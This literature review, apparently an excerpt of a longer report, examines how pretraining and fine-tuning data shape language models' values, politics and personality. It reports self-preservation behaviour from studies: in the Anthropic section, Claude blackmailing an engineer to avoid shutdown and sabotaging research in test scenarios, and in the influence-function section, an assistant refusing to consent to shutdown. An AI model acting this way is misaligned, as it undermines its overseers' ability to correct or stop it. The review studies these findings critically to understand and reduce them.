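Developers already train assistants not to deceive people, so it is hard to tell what a few documents on that subject add. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, instead studied concern for animal welfare, which ordinary training rarely addresses. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write about 2,500 documents that presented this concern as a normal part of competent work and linked it to AI assistants. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on documents of this kind and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

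The ANIMA test has 26 open-ended questions about situations such as farming, city planning and encounters with fictional species. A language model grades each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether it considers the animals' interests and whether it admits uncertainty. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for the copy trained on questions and answers. The gap shrank quickly when both copies were then trained on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

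| Ordinary training examples | After documents | After questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The last difference is not statistically significant. In a separate experiment, ordinary instruction data alone raised a base model's ANIMA score from 10% to between 17% and 20%, presumably because the model became better at answering questions. The score of the copy trained on questions and answers therefore may not show that unrelated training made it more compassionate.

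The initial comparison also favours the documents because they supplied 5.12 million training tokens, while the answers supplied only 0.19 million. The grader was the same Gemini model that wrote the documents, so it may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own writing. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh had other models write the documents, scores were eight or nine points lower. This fits that explanation, but scores would also be lower if the other models wrote worse documents.

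Although the documents never mentioned humans, models trained on them scored higher on a 15-question test of compassion for people than models trained on similar documents about urban density. The difference remained after ordinary fine-tuning. Tests of power-seeking, willingness to accept correction and resistance to harmful requests showed no significant change.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that their result conflicts with the persistence that Tice and colleagues found. They suggest that the order of training could explain the difference, since they added documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started with a base model. But one of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, in which ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion, also started with a base model. The amount of text seems at least as likely to matter, since even the late-stage models in Tice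 and colleagues' study trained on about 100 times as many tokens of synthetic documents.

### What Anthropic says about Claude

Anthropic has publicly blamed portrayals of AI for the behaviour of a released model. In 2025, its *Agentic misalignment* described simulations in which AI models, including Anthropic's, sometimes took harmful actions to avoid being replaced or to reach a goal. In one, Claude blackmailed an engineer who was going to shut it down. The people and companies were fictional, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

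*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined why Claude 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test. It considered three explanations: that safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, that the behaviour had spread from other training, or that safety training had left a gap, which the model filled with expectations from pretraining. It concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats, while the blackmail test gave the model tools and a task. On this view, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

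Anthropic made the claim more directly in a social media post, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company said it believed the behaviour came originally from internet text about evil, self-preserving AI. It added that post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

As evidence about pretraining, Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test where it could sabotage cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour partly to the name. They also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of new stories about AI characters who behave well, then on general chat data. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories. In a larger version of the experiment, stories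 combined with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements lasted through reinforcement learning.

These results support the idea that text about AI can influence how a large model acts. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public version, stresses that the stories and documents were very different from the tests. This makes the result more striking than a gain on questions similar to the training text. It also contrasts with the weak effect of fiction in the 6.9-billion-parameter models. A larger model may be better at applying a story's lesson to other situations, but the stories also differed, since Anthropic had them written to follow its constitution.

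The evidence that older stories about hostile AI caused the blackmail is weaker. New stories could reduce blackmail whatever its cause, so their success does not show that older ones caused it. Including tool descriptions in safety training also substantially reduced misbehaviour without adding stories, as did training on three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas. These results are good evidence of a gap in post-training, but they do not show which part of the pretraining data the model fell back on. To find out, Anthropic could pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with stories about hostile AI and one without, then give both the post-training that Claude 4 received. The closest existing test is the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model, but its filter also removed much other text.

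### From targeted text to domain weights

Synthetic documents about AI systems can influence a model more than a 1% share suggests, even though developers give books and code much larger weights, because hardly any other training text addresses the same question. Suppose 0.01% of ordinary web text shows an AI deciding whether to deceive its developers. Adding synthetic documents about such decisions with a weight of 1% makes them about 99% of the text on that subject. A test prompt that describes such a decision leads the model to draw on that text. Doubling the weight of forums from 5% to 10% changes the mix of text about any one situation far less.

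Ordinary domain weights could still influence how a model behaves as an AI, if sources differ in how they portray AI. If, for example, 60% of the AI characters in novels and 10% of the AI systems in news reports behave badly, and the two sources contain equal amounts of text about AI, then 35% of the portrayals show bad behaviour. Doubling the weight of novels would raise that to 43%. Doubling the weight of both sources would leave it at 35%, although the model would train on twice as much text about AI. This proportion can't be calculated from a table of domain weights, because stories about AI are spread across books, web pages and forums.

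The source weights would also give little information about timing, which made a large difference in the 6.9-billion-parameter models. In 2026, Minder, Jiao and colleagues showed that developers can change a model's responses to harmful requests without reweighting any source, by appending moral reflections to 10% of the pretraining documents.

An experiment by Brazilek and Tidmarsh comes closer to comparing targeted text with an ordinary domain. They trained one model on documents that favoured animal welfare without mentioning AI, and another on documents that presented the same concern as typical of AI assistants. The second model became noticeably more compassionate towards animals. Writing about a value therefore appears to affect an assistant more when it attributes the value to AI, at least for small amounts of text from one generator.

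The 1% experiments show that pretraining text can change a model's choices in situations the text describes, and sometimes in related ones. They cannot be used to predict the effect of adding 10% more books or forum posts, because none of the teams varied the share of a broad source. A direct test would change the share of naturally occurring science fiction or technology news, keep the total amount of training fixed, and evaluate the model on scenarios that nobody had consulted when choosing the text.

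## Further training on one domain: politics and personality

Researchers who cannot afford to pretrain many models can start from a finished one. They train several copies, each on a different kind of text, and test whether the copies answer differently. Gandhi and colleagues used this method, called continued pretraining, to train Llama to check its work, and other teams have used it to study political leanings and personality. A run may need only tens of millions of tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. Since the copies start from the same parameters, differences between them come from the further training, though chance variation in that training can contribute.

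### Why a final dose differs from a share of the mixture

Continued pretraining probably exaggerates the effect a domain would have in a mixture, because it gives that domain all of the weight. In the earlier forum example, doubling the weight of forums raised the chance of a rude reply to a neutral prompt only from 2.9% to 3.8%. If the same idealised model then trains on forum text alone, its loss is lowest when it assigns rude replies a probability of 20%, the rate in forums, after every prompt. Because the new text contains no other sources, nothing in it trains the model to limit the forum's manner to forum prompts. A real run moves toward the 20% rate but stops well short of it.

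The new text also comes last in training. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, safety text protected refusals only when it came last. Further training usually raises the learning rate again, so each new document changes the parameters more than it would have at the end of the original run.

Continued pretraining can also miss effects. A source present from the beginning may influence which patterns the network represents distinctly, as 4chan text apparently did for toxicity. A short run on a finished model may mostly change how often the model uses patterns it already has. Continued pretraining can therefore suggest the direction of an effect, but there is no known way to calculate from the size of that effect how much changing the domain's weight in the pretraining mix would matter.

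If researchers compare a copy trained further on one domain only with the original model, they cannot separate the effect of the domain from that of further training in general. They also need a copy given the same amount of further training on different text.

### Partisan news and Reddit text

A well-known political experiment of this kind is now mainly of historical interest because it used two models from 2019. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained copies of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six collections of similar size, which held left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. The team removed posts that a classifier rated as hateful, in order to study partisan text that was not abusive.

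The team then gave the models the political compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to calculate a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. Positive scores are conservative on the social axis and right-wing on the economic one. RoBERTa fills in missing words rather than writing replies, so the team compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "agree" and "disagree" in a sentence about each statement. GPT-2 wrote replies, and another model classified whether they agreed with the statement.

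The models' scores generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they trained on. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit text. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. News changed its economic score more than Reddit did, by 0.90 points compared with 0.61. Shifts in opposite directions presumably cancel out in the 1.60 average, because the six-point shift alone, spread over three Reddit collections, would average two points. More epochs and more partisan text did not push the models to the extremes, so even undiluted partisan text had a limited effect on this test.

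Feng and colleagues also tested whether the shifts affected performance on practical tasks. They trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan copies on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation. On one hate speech dataset, the five models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless text) was between 88.3% and 88.8%. On misinformation, it was 88.8% for the original and 86.0% for the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit text.

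The models differed more in which cases they got right. On hate speech against Black people, the copy trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, they scored 86.2 and 86.9. The paper describes right-leaning models as better at detecting hatred of dominant groups, but they were not consistently better. On hate speech against men, right-leaning news gave the highest score of the four partisan copies (86.9) and right-leaning Reddit text the lowest (83.7). Both left-leaning and right-leaning models were stricter with misinformation from outlets of the opposite leaning. The partisan text thus still had some influence after the models had trained on labelled examples.

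Feng and colleagues found that the BERT family of models, which includes RoBERTa, gave more socially conservative answers than the GPT family. They suggest this may be because books, which had a large role in early pretraining, are more conservative than modern web text. But the two families also differ in design, and the later GPT models were trained on human feedback, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the books. The team also acknowledges criticism of the political compass test for its vague statements, unclear scoring and focus on Western debates.

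### Chinese state-coordinated media

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined a training experiment with evidence about real training data. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that an earlier study had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, for phrasing shared with these articles.

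About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, which is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia's website. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a count of official sources would miss most of this text. A match means that two documents share long stretches of wording, and many matched pages also contain other material.

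To test whether commercial models had memorised phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles, the team gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word examples. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This suggests that their training data contained the state-coordinated material too.

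For the training experiment, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, whose pretraining data contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, one on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, and one on ordinary Chinese web text from CulturaX. The unscripted articles matched the scripted ones in broad topic, year and length, and the web documents matched them in length. They trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples of 512 tokens, or about 33 million tokens. They saved each copy ten times during training, then fine-tuned every saved version and the original model on the same 6,706 instructions, most of them in English.

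GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of the original model. After 6,400 examples, or about 3.3 million tokens, the version trained on scripted news gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After all 64,000 examples, the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy, while the version trained on web text still called it autocratic.

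All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The comparison with unscripted news is the most informative because both copies had trained on Chinese newspaper articles about similar topics. However, a rate of 80% measures only how often an answer was more favourable, so a model whose answers were slightly more favourable every time would score 100%. The team also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

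The results held for Llama 3.1 8B and when the training could change less of the model. But when the team translated the instructions into Chinese, the difference from the original model shrank. A commercial assistant receives far more post-training than 6,706 examples, probably including some in Chinese, so the main experiment may overstate how much of the effect would reach users. Waight and colleagues warn that text seen last probably has more influence, and they present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism. All of the added text was scripted news, whereas about 1 in 60 Chinese CulturaX documents matched state-coordinated media.

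They then asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer came from which language, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable to China 75% of the time. For questions about other countries, they favoured the Chinese answers 53% of the time, close to chance. When another model judged the answers, Claude and other GPT models showed the same pattern for China. Across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, models tended to favour the government more in the local language if the country's press was less free. The original audits used older models, but the team reports that the results held when it repeated the audits with newer ones.

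These audits are consistent with the proposed mechanism but cannot establish it. In the training experiment, ordinary Chinese web text also made answers more favourable, so a gap between languages could arise without any scripted news. Developers may also do less post-training in smaller languages. Waight and colleagues accept that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results as a whole. Strong evidence shows that a small amount of state-scripted text can change a model's political answers when it comes last in training. It remains unknown how much of the gap in commercial models comes from the 1.64%.

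### Two encyclopedias and a finished assistant

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) applies the same idea to two reference works. One copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was trained on political text from Wikipedia, and another on matching text from Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. Each copy then held political conversations with simulated users. The Wikipedia copy adopted the views of left-leaning users 13.1 percentage points more often than those of right-leaning users, while the Grokipedia copy adopted them 1.2 points less often. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two copies is 11.9 to 16.9 points.

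Both copies of the model had further training, so any general effect of that training should largely cancel out when they are compared. The result is good evidence that sources of the same genre can differ in their political influence on a model. It does not show whether replacing Wikipedia with Grokipedia in a pretraining mixture would have a noticeable effect, since an encyclopedia may make up only a few percent of the mixture or less.

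Post-training might also hide such a shift. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers pushed the internal states of a base model and its assistant version in partisan directions. On political prompts, the base model's text became partisan while the assistant's stayed balanced, even though a measure of the assistant's internal state moved just as far. The study used steering instead of training and covered 12 prompts, but it suggests that a political change in a base model can persist inside an assistant without appearing in its answers.

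### Personality scores after training on parts of the Pile

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, used continued pretraining to compare many ordinary domains. They made eleven variants of Llama-3-8B, each trained on one to three parts of the Pile, and named each variant after a character. The "patent strategist", for example, trained on court opinions and philosophy papers but no patents. They took about 68.6 million tokens from each part, the size of the smallest part. The paper describes the training volumes as equal, but unless they divided that amount among the parts, a variant with three parts trained on three times as much text as a variant with one.

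Each variant then answered the Machine Personality Inventory, a questionnaire of about 1,000 items based on the "Big Five" personality traits. For each item, the model selects how well a description fits it, and each answer is scored from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3.

| Variant | Added text | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
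| Original Llama-3-8B | none | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3.07 | 3.14 |
| Literary classicist | Gutenberg books | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 3.03 | 2.75 |
| Cultural scholar | Gutenberg books, Wikipedia | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 3.06 |
| Health advisor | biomedical papers, Wikipedia | 3.27 | 3.46 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 3.15 |
| Biomedical expert | biomedical papers, grant abstracts | 3.05 | 3.06 | 3.13 | 3.05 | 3.03 |
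| Scientific scholar | arXiv, philosophy papers, grant abstracts | 3.14 | 3.13 | 3.06 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Scientific mathematician | arXiv, DM Mathematics | 2.95 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 3.14 | 2.98 |
| Legal analyst | court opinions | 2.77 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.85 |
| Patent strategist | court opinions, philosophy papers | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.84 |
| Business advisor | Enron emails, Stack Exchange, Hacker News | 2.84 | 3.22 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 2.99 |
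| Technical communicator | Stack Exchange, GitHub | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Inventive technologist | Hacker News, GitHub | 2.93 | 3.13 | 2.91 | 3.11 | 2.87 |

All 60 scores lie within half a point of the midpoint. A model that picked its answers at random would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41 across items. The original model's standard deviations are between 1.32 and 1.44, so its answers are hard to distinguish from slightly biased random choices. A model that always picked the same option would also score about 3 if half the items were worded in reverse.

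The paper calls the mathematician's agreeableness of 3.14 high and the technical communicator's 2.88 low. To judge that difference, we need its standard error, which depends on the number of items. The paper doesn't give the number per trait, but an even split would make it about 200. The standard deviations for these two scores are 1.43 and 1.22, so

standard error = √(1.43²/200 + 1.22²/200) ≈ 0.13

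The difference of 0.26 is about twice its standard error, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.52. That would be borderline evidence for a single comparison, but it is weaker here because eleven variants form 55 pairs for each trait. The mathematician model differs from the original by 0.07, or half a standard error.

The same reasoning applies to the spread of all eleven variants. If they had identical dispositions and differed only by chance from item to item, the gap between the highest and lowest score on a trait would average about 0.29. The actual gaps are 0.25 for extraversion, 0.28 for agreeableness, 0.40 for neuroticism, 0.50 for openness and 0.53 for conscientiousness. Only the last two exceed 0.42, a gap that chance alone would reach about one time in twenty. These calculations treat the models' answers as independent. Because all the variants answered the same items,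 an item-by-item comparison could be more precise, but it would need the individual answers.

The gaps in openness and conscientiousness may therefore be real differences between these particular models, but the added text need not have caused them. Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs, so nobody knows how much two copies would differ after training on separate samples of the same text.

Extraversion did fall in every variant, from 3.33 to between 2.91 and 3.16, whether the model trained on novels, court opinions or code. Because the drop was so general, it probably comes from the further training itself, or from an unusually high score for the original model. All eleven variants also scored below the original on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, so the training may have damaged the model somewhat. A copy trained on the same number of tokens of ordinary web text would have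 shown how much of either change to expect from any text.

### From the wording of a text to a trait

Wang and colleagues also claim to have found what causes the traits. They measured five linguistic features in a 200,000-token sample of each variant's training text, and expected each to affect a particular trait. The correlations in the table were calculated from the paper's published scores for the eleven variants.

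| Feature of the text | How they measured it | Expected effect | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | share of sentences that are imperatives | more extraversion | −0.32 |
| Variety of vocabulary | distinct words divided by all words | more openness | −0.13 |
| Sentence length | average number of tokens | more conscientiousness | +0.34 |
| Swings in sentiment | standard deviation of sentence scores | more neuroticism | −0.32 |
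| Detachment | impersonal minus personal pronouns, per token | less agreeableness | −0.09 |

Three of the five correlations have the wrong sign, including the one between commands and extraversion, which the paper's introduction gives as its example of a cause. With eleven variants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.60 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none comes close. Eleven variants are also too few to rule the links out. For commands and extraversion, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.77 to 0.35.

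The paper instead explains the variants one at a time. The mathematician's text has the most commands, but the mathematician scores only 2.99 for extraversion. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the "we" of academic writing, which they think made the model cooperative and agreeable. However, DM Mathematics is a collection of computer-generated exercises, many phrased as commands, though they describe it as mathematics papers. That would explain the high share of commands and the small vocabulary without any influence on character.

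The technical communicator's text also has many personal pronouns, but the variant scored low on agreeableness. Here the explanation is that people on technical forums use "I" and "you" to correct each other, with large swings in sentiment. The business advisor is a counterexample, because its text is close to the communicator's on all five measures, with almost the same detachment (−0.023 and −0.022) and similar swings in sentiment (0.214 and 0.233), but its agreeableness is 3.08, one of the higher scores. With five measures and eleven variants, it is easy to find some combination of measures that fits each score after seeing it.

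The same problem affects the paper's claim that suppressing social traits improves complex reasoning. The paper compares five traits with seven subject groups on two benchmarks, which makes 70 correlations, so three or four should pass the 5% significance threshold by chance. The main correlations it cites, such as 0.48 between extraversion and social science, would not pass that threshold even if they were the only ones tested.

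Even a strong correlation would not establish a cause, because these texts differ in subject, format, age and authorship as well as wording. Wang and colleagues describe the link as causal, although they acknowledge that all their results come from one base model.

### What would make such claims credible

Repeat runs would help most. Researchers could train five copies of the model on each kind of text, giving each copy a different sample in a different order, and then compare how much models differ across domains with how much they differ within one. They would also need a control trained on ordinary web text and at least one other base model.

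The questionnaire itself also needs checking. A model with a stable trait should answer consistently when researchers reorder the options, reword an item or reverse its meaning, and its answers should match its behaviour elsewhere. For example, if one copy is more extraverted, people who don't know which copy they are reading should find its open-ended replies more talkative or assertive.

To test whether training on commands makes a model more extraverted, researchers could have a model write the same information twice, once as commands and once as descriptions, then train one set of model copies on each version. Gandhi and colleagues used rewritten mathematical pages as a similar control.

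Such a design would show the effect of further training. To learn about mixtures, researchers would then have to spread the same text through ordinary pretraining data in several proportions, such as 1%, 5% and 20%, and give every model the same post-training. Post-training could remove much of the effect, as it did for personality scores in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

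## Comparing corpora with models and tracing answers to documents

Researchers can also study models that others have trained. If the training text is public, they can compare the opinions in it with those the model expresses, or search it for the documents that contributed most to a particular answer. This lets them study ordinary pretraining data and larger models than they could afford to train. But the models differ in many ways besides their mixtures, and nobody varied one source while keeping the rest fixed.

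### Political stances in text and in models

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models. They chose Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training data do not overlap, for that reason. They removed code, mathematics and text in other languages, then had two language models label each remaining document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

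| Training data | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left ÷ right | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
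| Example answers | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every collection, by the widest margin in the post-training data. The classifier that labeled the documents may understate the imbalance, because on a set of news articles it found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. A separate count, based on the known leanings of news outlets, showed an imbalance in the same direction in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb.

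The last column comes from a second analysis, of eight policy issues such as migration, social welfare and environmental protection. For each issue, the team counted the documents that support a policy (S) and those that oppose it (O), and calculated the stance of the text as

(S − O) / (S + O)

The researchers measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European websites that help voters compare parties. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each. They then correlated the eight stances in the text with those of the model. The correlation averages 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs.

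A correlation based on eight points is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 is not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the model's many invalid answers.

A bigger problem is that the four pretraining corpora agree with one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model M matches its own corpus A, and A matches another corpus B, then M has to match B fairly well too:

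r(M,B) ≥ r(M,A) r(A,B) − √((1 − r(M,A)²)(1 − r(A,B)²))

Olmo 3 has a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3, and the corpora have a correlation of 0.96 with each other. Olmo 3 must therefore have a correlation of at least 0.77 with a corpus it was not trained on. We would expect a strong correlation between a model and a corpus if models absorb the stances in their training text, but also if all these models and corpora resemble English-language writing on the web.

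The measure also leaves out a domain's share of the corpus, which is what a domain weight controls. If a developer doubled the share of political text but kept its balance of opinion the same, S and O would both double and the stance of the corpus would not change. The correlation would also stay the same if every stance in a model became half as strong. Differences between the corpora could still be informative, but they don't match the differences between the models neatly. The Pile has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text among the pretraining corpora, yet Pythia is the only model that slightly favours restrictive migration policy. The comparison covers only three base models, one of which often failed to give a valid answer, so it is weak evidence for or against an effect of the corpus.

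Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, and concluded that most of the match between data and model comes from pretraining. That is plausible, but the post-training data lean the same way too, so they could produce the same stances on their own. The team describes its correlations as "associative rather than causal".

### Supreme Court cases

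*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) used more questions and also compared models with corpora they had not been trained on. Its 32 questions come from a survey about US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. The researchers searched five public corpora by keyword for documents on each case, and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision. For one case, about lethal injection, they found 206 documents in Dolma, the corpus used to train earlier Olmo models. Eight models then answered each question 30 times.

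Two assistants from the Olmo project correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. With 32 questions, the 95% confidence interval for 0.63 is about 0.36 to 0.80. But six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma and with two other corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR. One of the six was GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed. BLOOMZ was trained on a version of OSCAR but showed no significant correlation with it. Xu and colleagues suggest that text in other languages influenced its answers.

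The team also compared the models with survey respondents. GPT-4o and the two Olmo assistants matched the three corpora significantly better than they matched Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole. This is evidence that the models' answers resemble web text more than public opinion, but it doesn't show that a model resembles its own training mixture more than another model's. The team found no significant correlation with post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found their highest correlation there. The two studies used different models, questions and ways of finding relevant text, so it's hard to say why their results differ.

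Both results are consistent with the experiments on partisan further training, which showed that political text can shift a model's answers. The correlations also show that the models' stances resemble those in real pretraining data, but they can't be used to estimate how much reweighting news or forums would change a model.

### Data shares across 92 models

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with different domain weights. They recorded the size, design and training data of 92 open base models released between 2019 and 2024, and trained a regression model based on decision trees to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. Using design and training data as well as model size and number of training tokens reduced the prediction error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark.

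Models with more than about 20% to 25% code tended to score better on programming and worse on language tasks. A share of 15% to 25% seemed to balance the two, which roughly agrees with the results of controlled changes in code share. These findings concern ability, and the result closest to a disposition is that models whose writing resembled web pages tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A model can fail such a question even if it could state the correct answer in another context.

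That finding relies on an unusual way of estimating unpublished domain weights. The team had each model write between 5,000 and 10,000 texts with no prompt, then used another model to sort them into web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing. Where the real mixture was known, the share of web-like text in a model's output correlated at 0.92 with the share of web text in its training data. The source-inference account predicts this link for text written without a prompt. The match was weaker for finer features of style, such as sentence length and grammatical complexity. A model's unprompted output therefore seems to be a better guide to the kinds of text it was trained on than to the style of that text.

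The regression may also not separate the effects of data from other differences among the 92 models. Developers often used more code or synthetic text in later years, when they had also improved other parts of training. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a small check, pretraining models of 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each. As they had predicted, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell as the share of web text rose. But a more sensitive measure based on loss was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%, so the check only partly supports the trend.

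### How an influence function works

Correlation compares whole collections with whole models, while tracing looks for the training documents that made a single answer more likely. The direct test would be to retrain the model with one document added and see how the answer changes, but nobody can do that for billions of documents. An *influence function* estimates that change from the finished model.

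The estimate combines three things. One is the direction in which the document would move the model's parameters if it counted slightly more in training. Another is the resistance from all the other training text, since moving a parameter usually makes the model worse at predicting something else. The last is how sensitive the answer is to the parameters that move. In symbols,

influence of z on the answer ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

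where L(z) is the loss on document z, f is the log probability of the answer, and ∇ denotes the slope with respect to each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves upwards when the parameters change.

In a model with a single parameter, increasing that parameter might lower the document's loss at a rate of 3 and raise the answer's log probability at a rate of 2. If the curvature is 6, giving the document a small extra weight ε moves the parameter by 3ε/6, or 0.5ε, which raises the answer's log probability by 2 × 0.5ε, or ε. If the other training text constrained the parameter ten times more strongly, with a curvature of 60, the log probability would rise by only 0.1ε.

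A large model has billions of parameters, and the Hessian has a row and a column for each of them, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found an approximation that takes little enough computation to use on models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work of this kind had 300 million.

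The same calculation could, in principle, estimate the effect of changing a domain's weight in the training mix. The training loss is a weighted average over domains, so the effect of slightly raising one domain's weight is roughly the average influence of its documents minus the average influence of the documents they replace. For example, a researcher could estimate how extra forum text would change the gap between the probabilities of a rude and a polite reply to the same message. Grosse and colleagues instead looked for the individual passages with the most influence.

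### An answer about being shut down

In one example, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says that it enjoys living and learning. Grosse and colleagues searched for the pretraining passages that most increased the probability of this reply in two models, one with 810 million parameters and one with 52 billion.

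The top 20 passages for the smaller model shared short strings of words with the exchange but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. Another was about Israeli coalition politics and included the claim that a government had no right to continue existing.

For the larger model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, seems lonely and asks the departing crew why they can't stay. The next most influential described a man close to death in a desert, facing a snake. The team found a third passage, a comic dialogue between the body parts of someone with a chronic illness, in a search narrowed by shared vocabulary. These passages share few words with the assistant's reply, but all concern the wish to go on living or to avoid a parting.

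The Hal passage supports the idea that fiction about AI contributes to how a model speaks as an AI, though Hal isn't hostile in this scene. The other two passages don't mention AI, so a filter like the one Tice and colleagues used to remove AI documents would probably have kept them. A developer who wanted to change the assistant's reply by reweighting sources would have trouble deciding which ones to reduce, because the relevant passages come from writing about people as well as machines.

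However, this is one answer from one model, and the team also found that influence is usually spread over many passages. A few passages have much more influence than the rest, but not enough to explain typical behaviour as memorisation of a few documents. The top three passages are therefore examples of what influenced the answer, and may account for only a small part of the total effect.

### Reasoning and procedures

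*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traces answers that require reasoning back to pretraining documents. According to a summary by Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, the influential text is spread across many documents and tends to be procedural, meaning that it shows how to do something. For example, a worked solution or a piece of code can show how to find a slope without containing the numbers in the question.

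If models learn methods from such documents, the share of procedural text in a mixture could matter more for reasoning than the share of any subject. Domain labels would capture this share poorly, because procedures appear in textbooks, forum answers and code. Wettig and colleagues' format labels, which include tutorials, might capture it better. But a document can make a correct answer more likely without changing how the model usually reaches it. To study reasoning style, researchers would need to compare two solutions to the same problem, one in prose and one in code, and trace which documents make the model more likely to choose each.

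### What tracing leaves out

Earlier research found that influence functions often fail to match the result of retraining a network without a given document. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret them as estimates of the effect of a small adjustment near a trained model's final parameters. They expect the method to miss larger reorganisations during training. If Li and colleagues are right that 4chan text affects how distinctly a model represents toxicity, that effect would be one such reorganisation.

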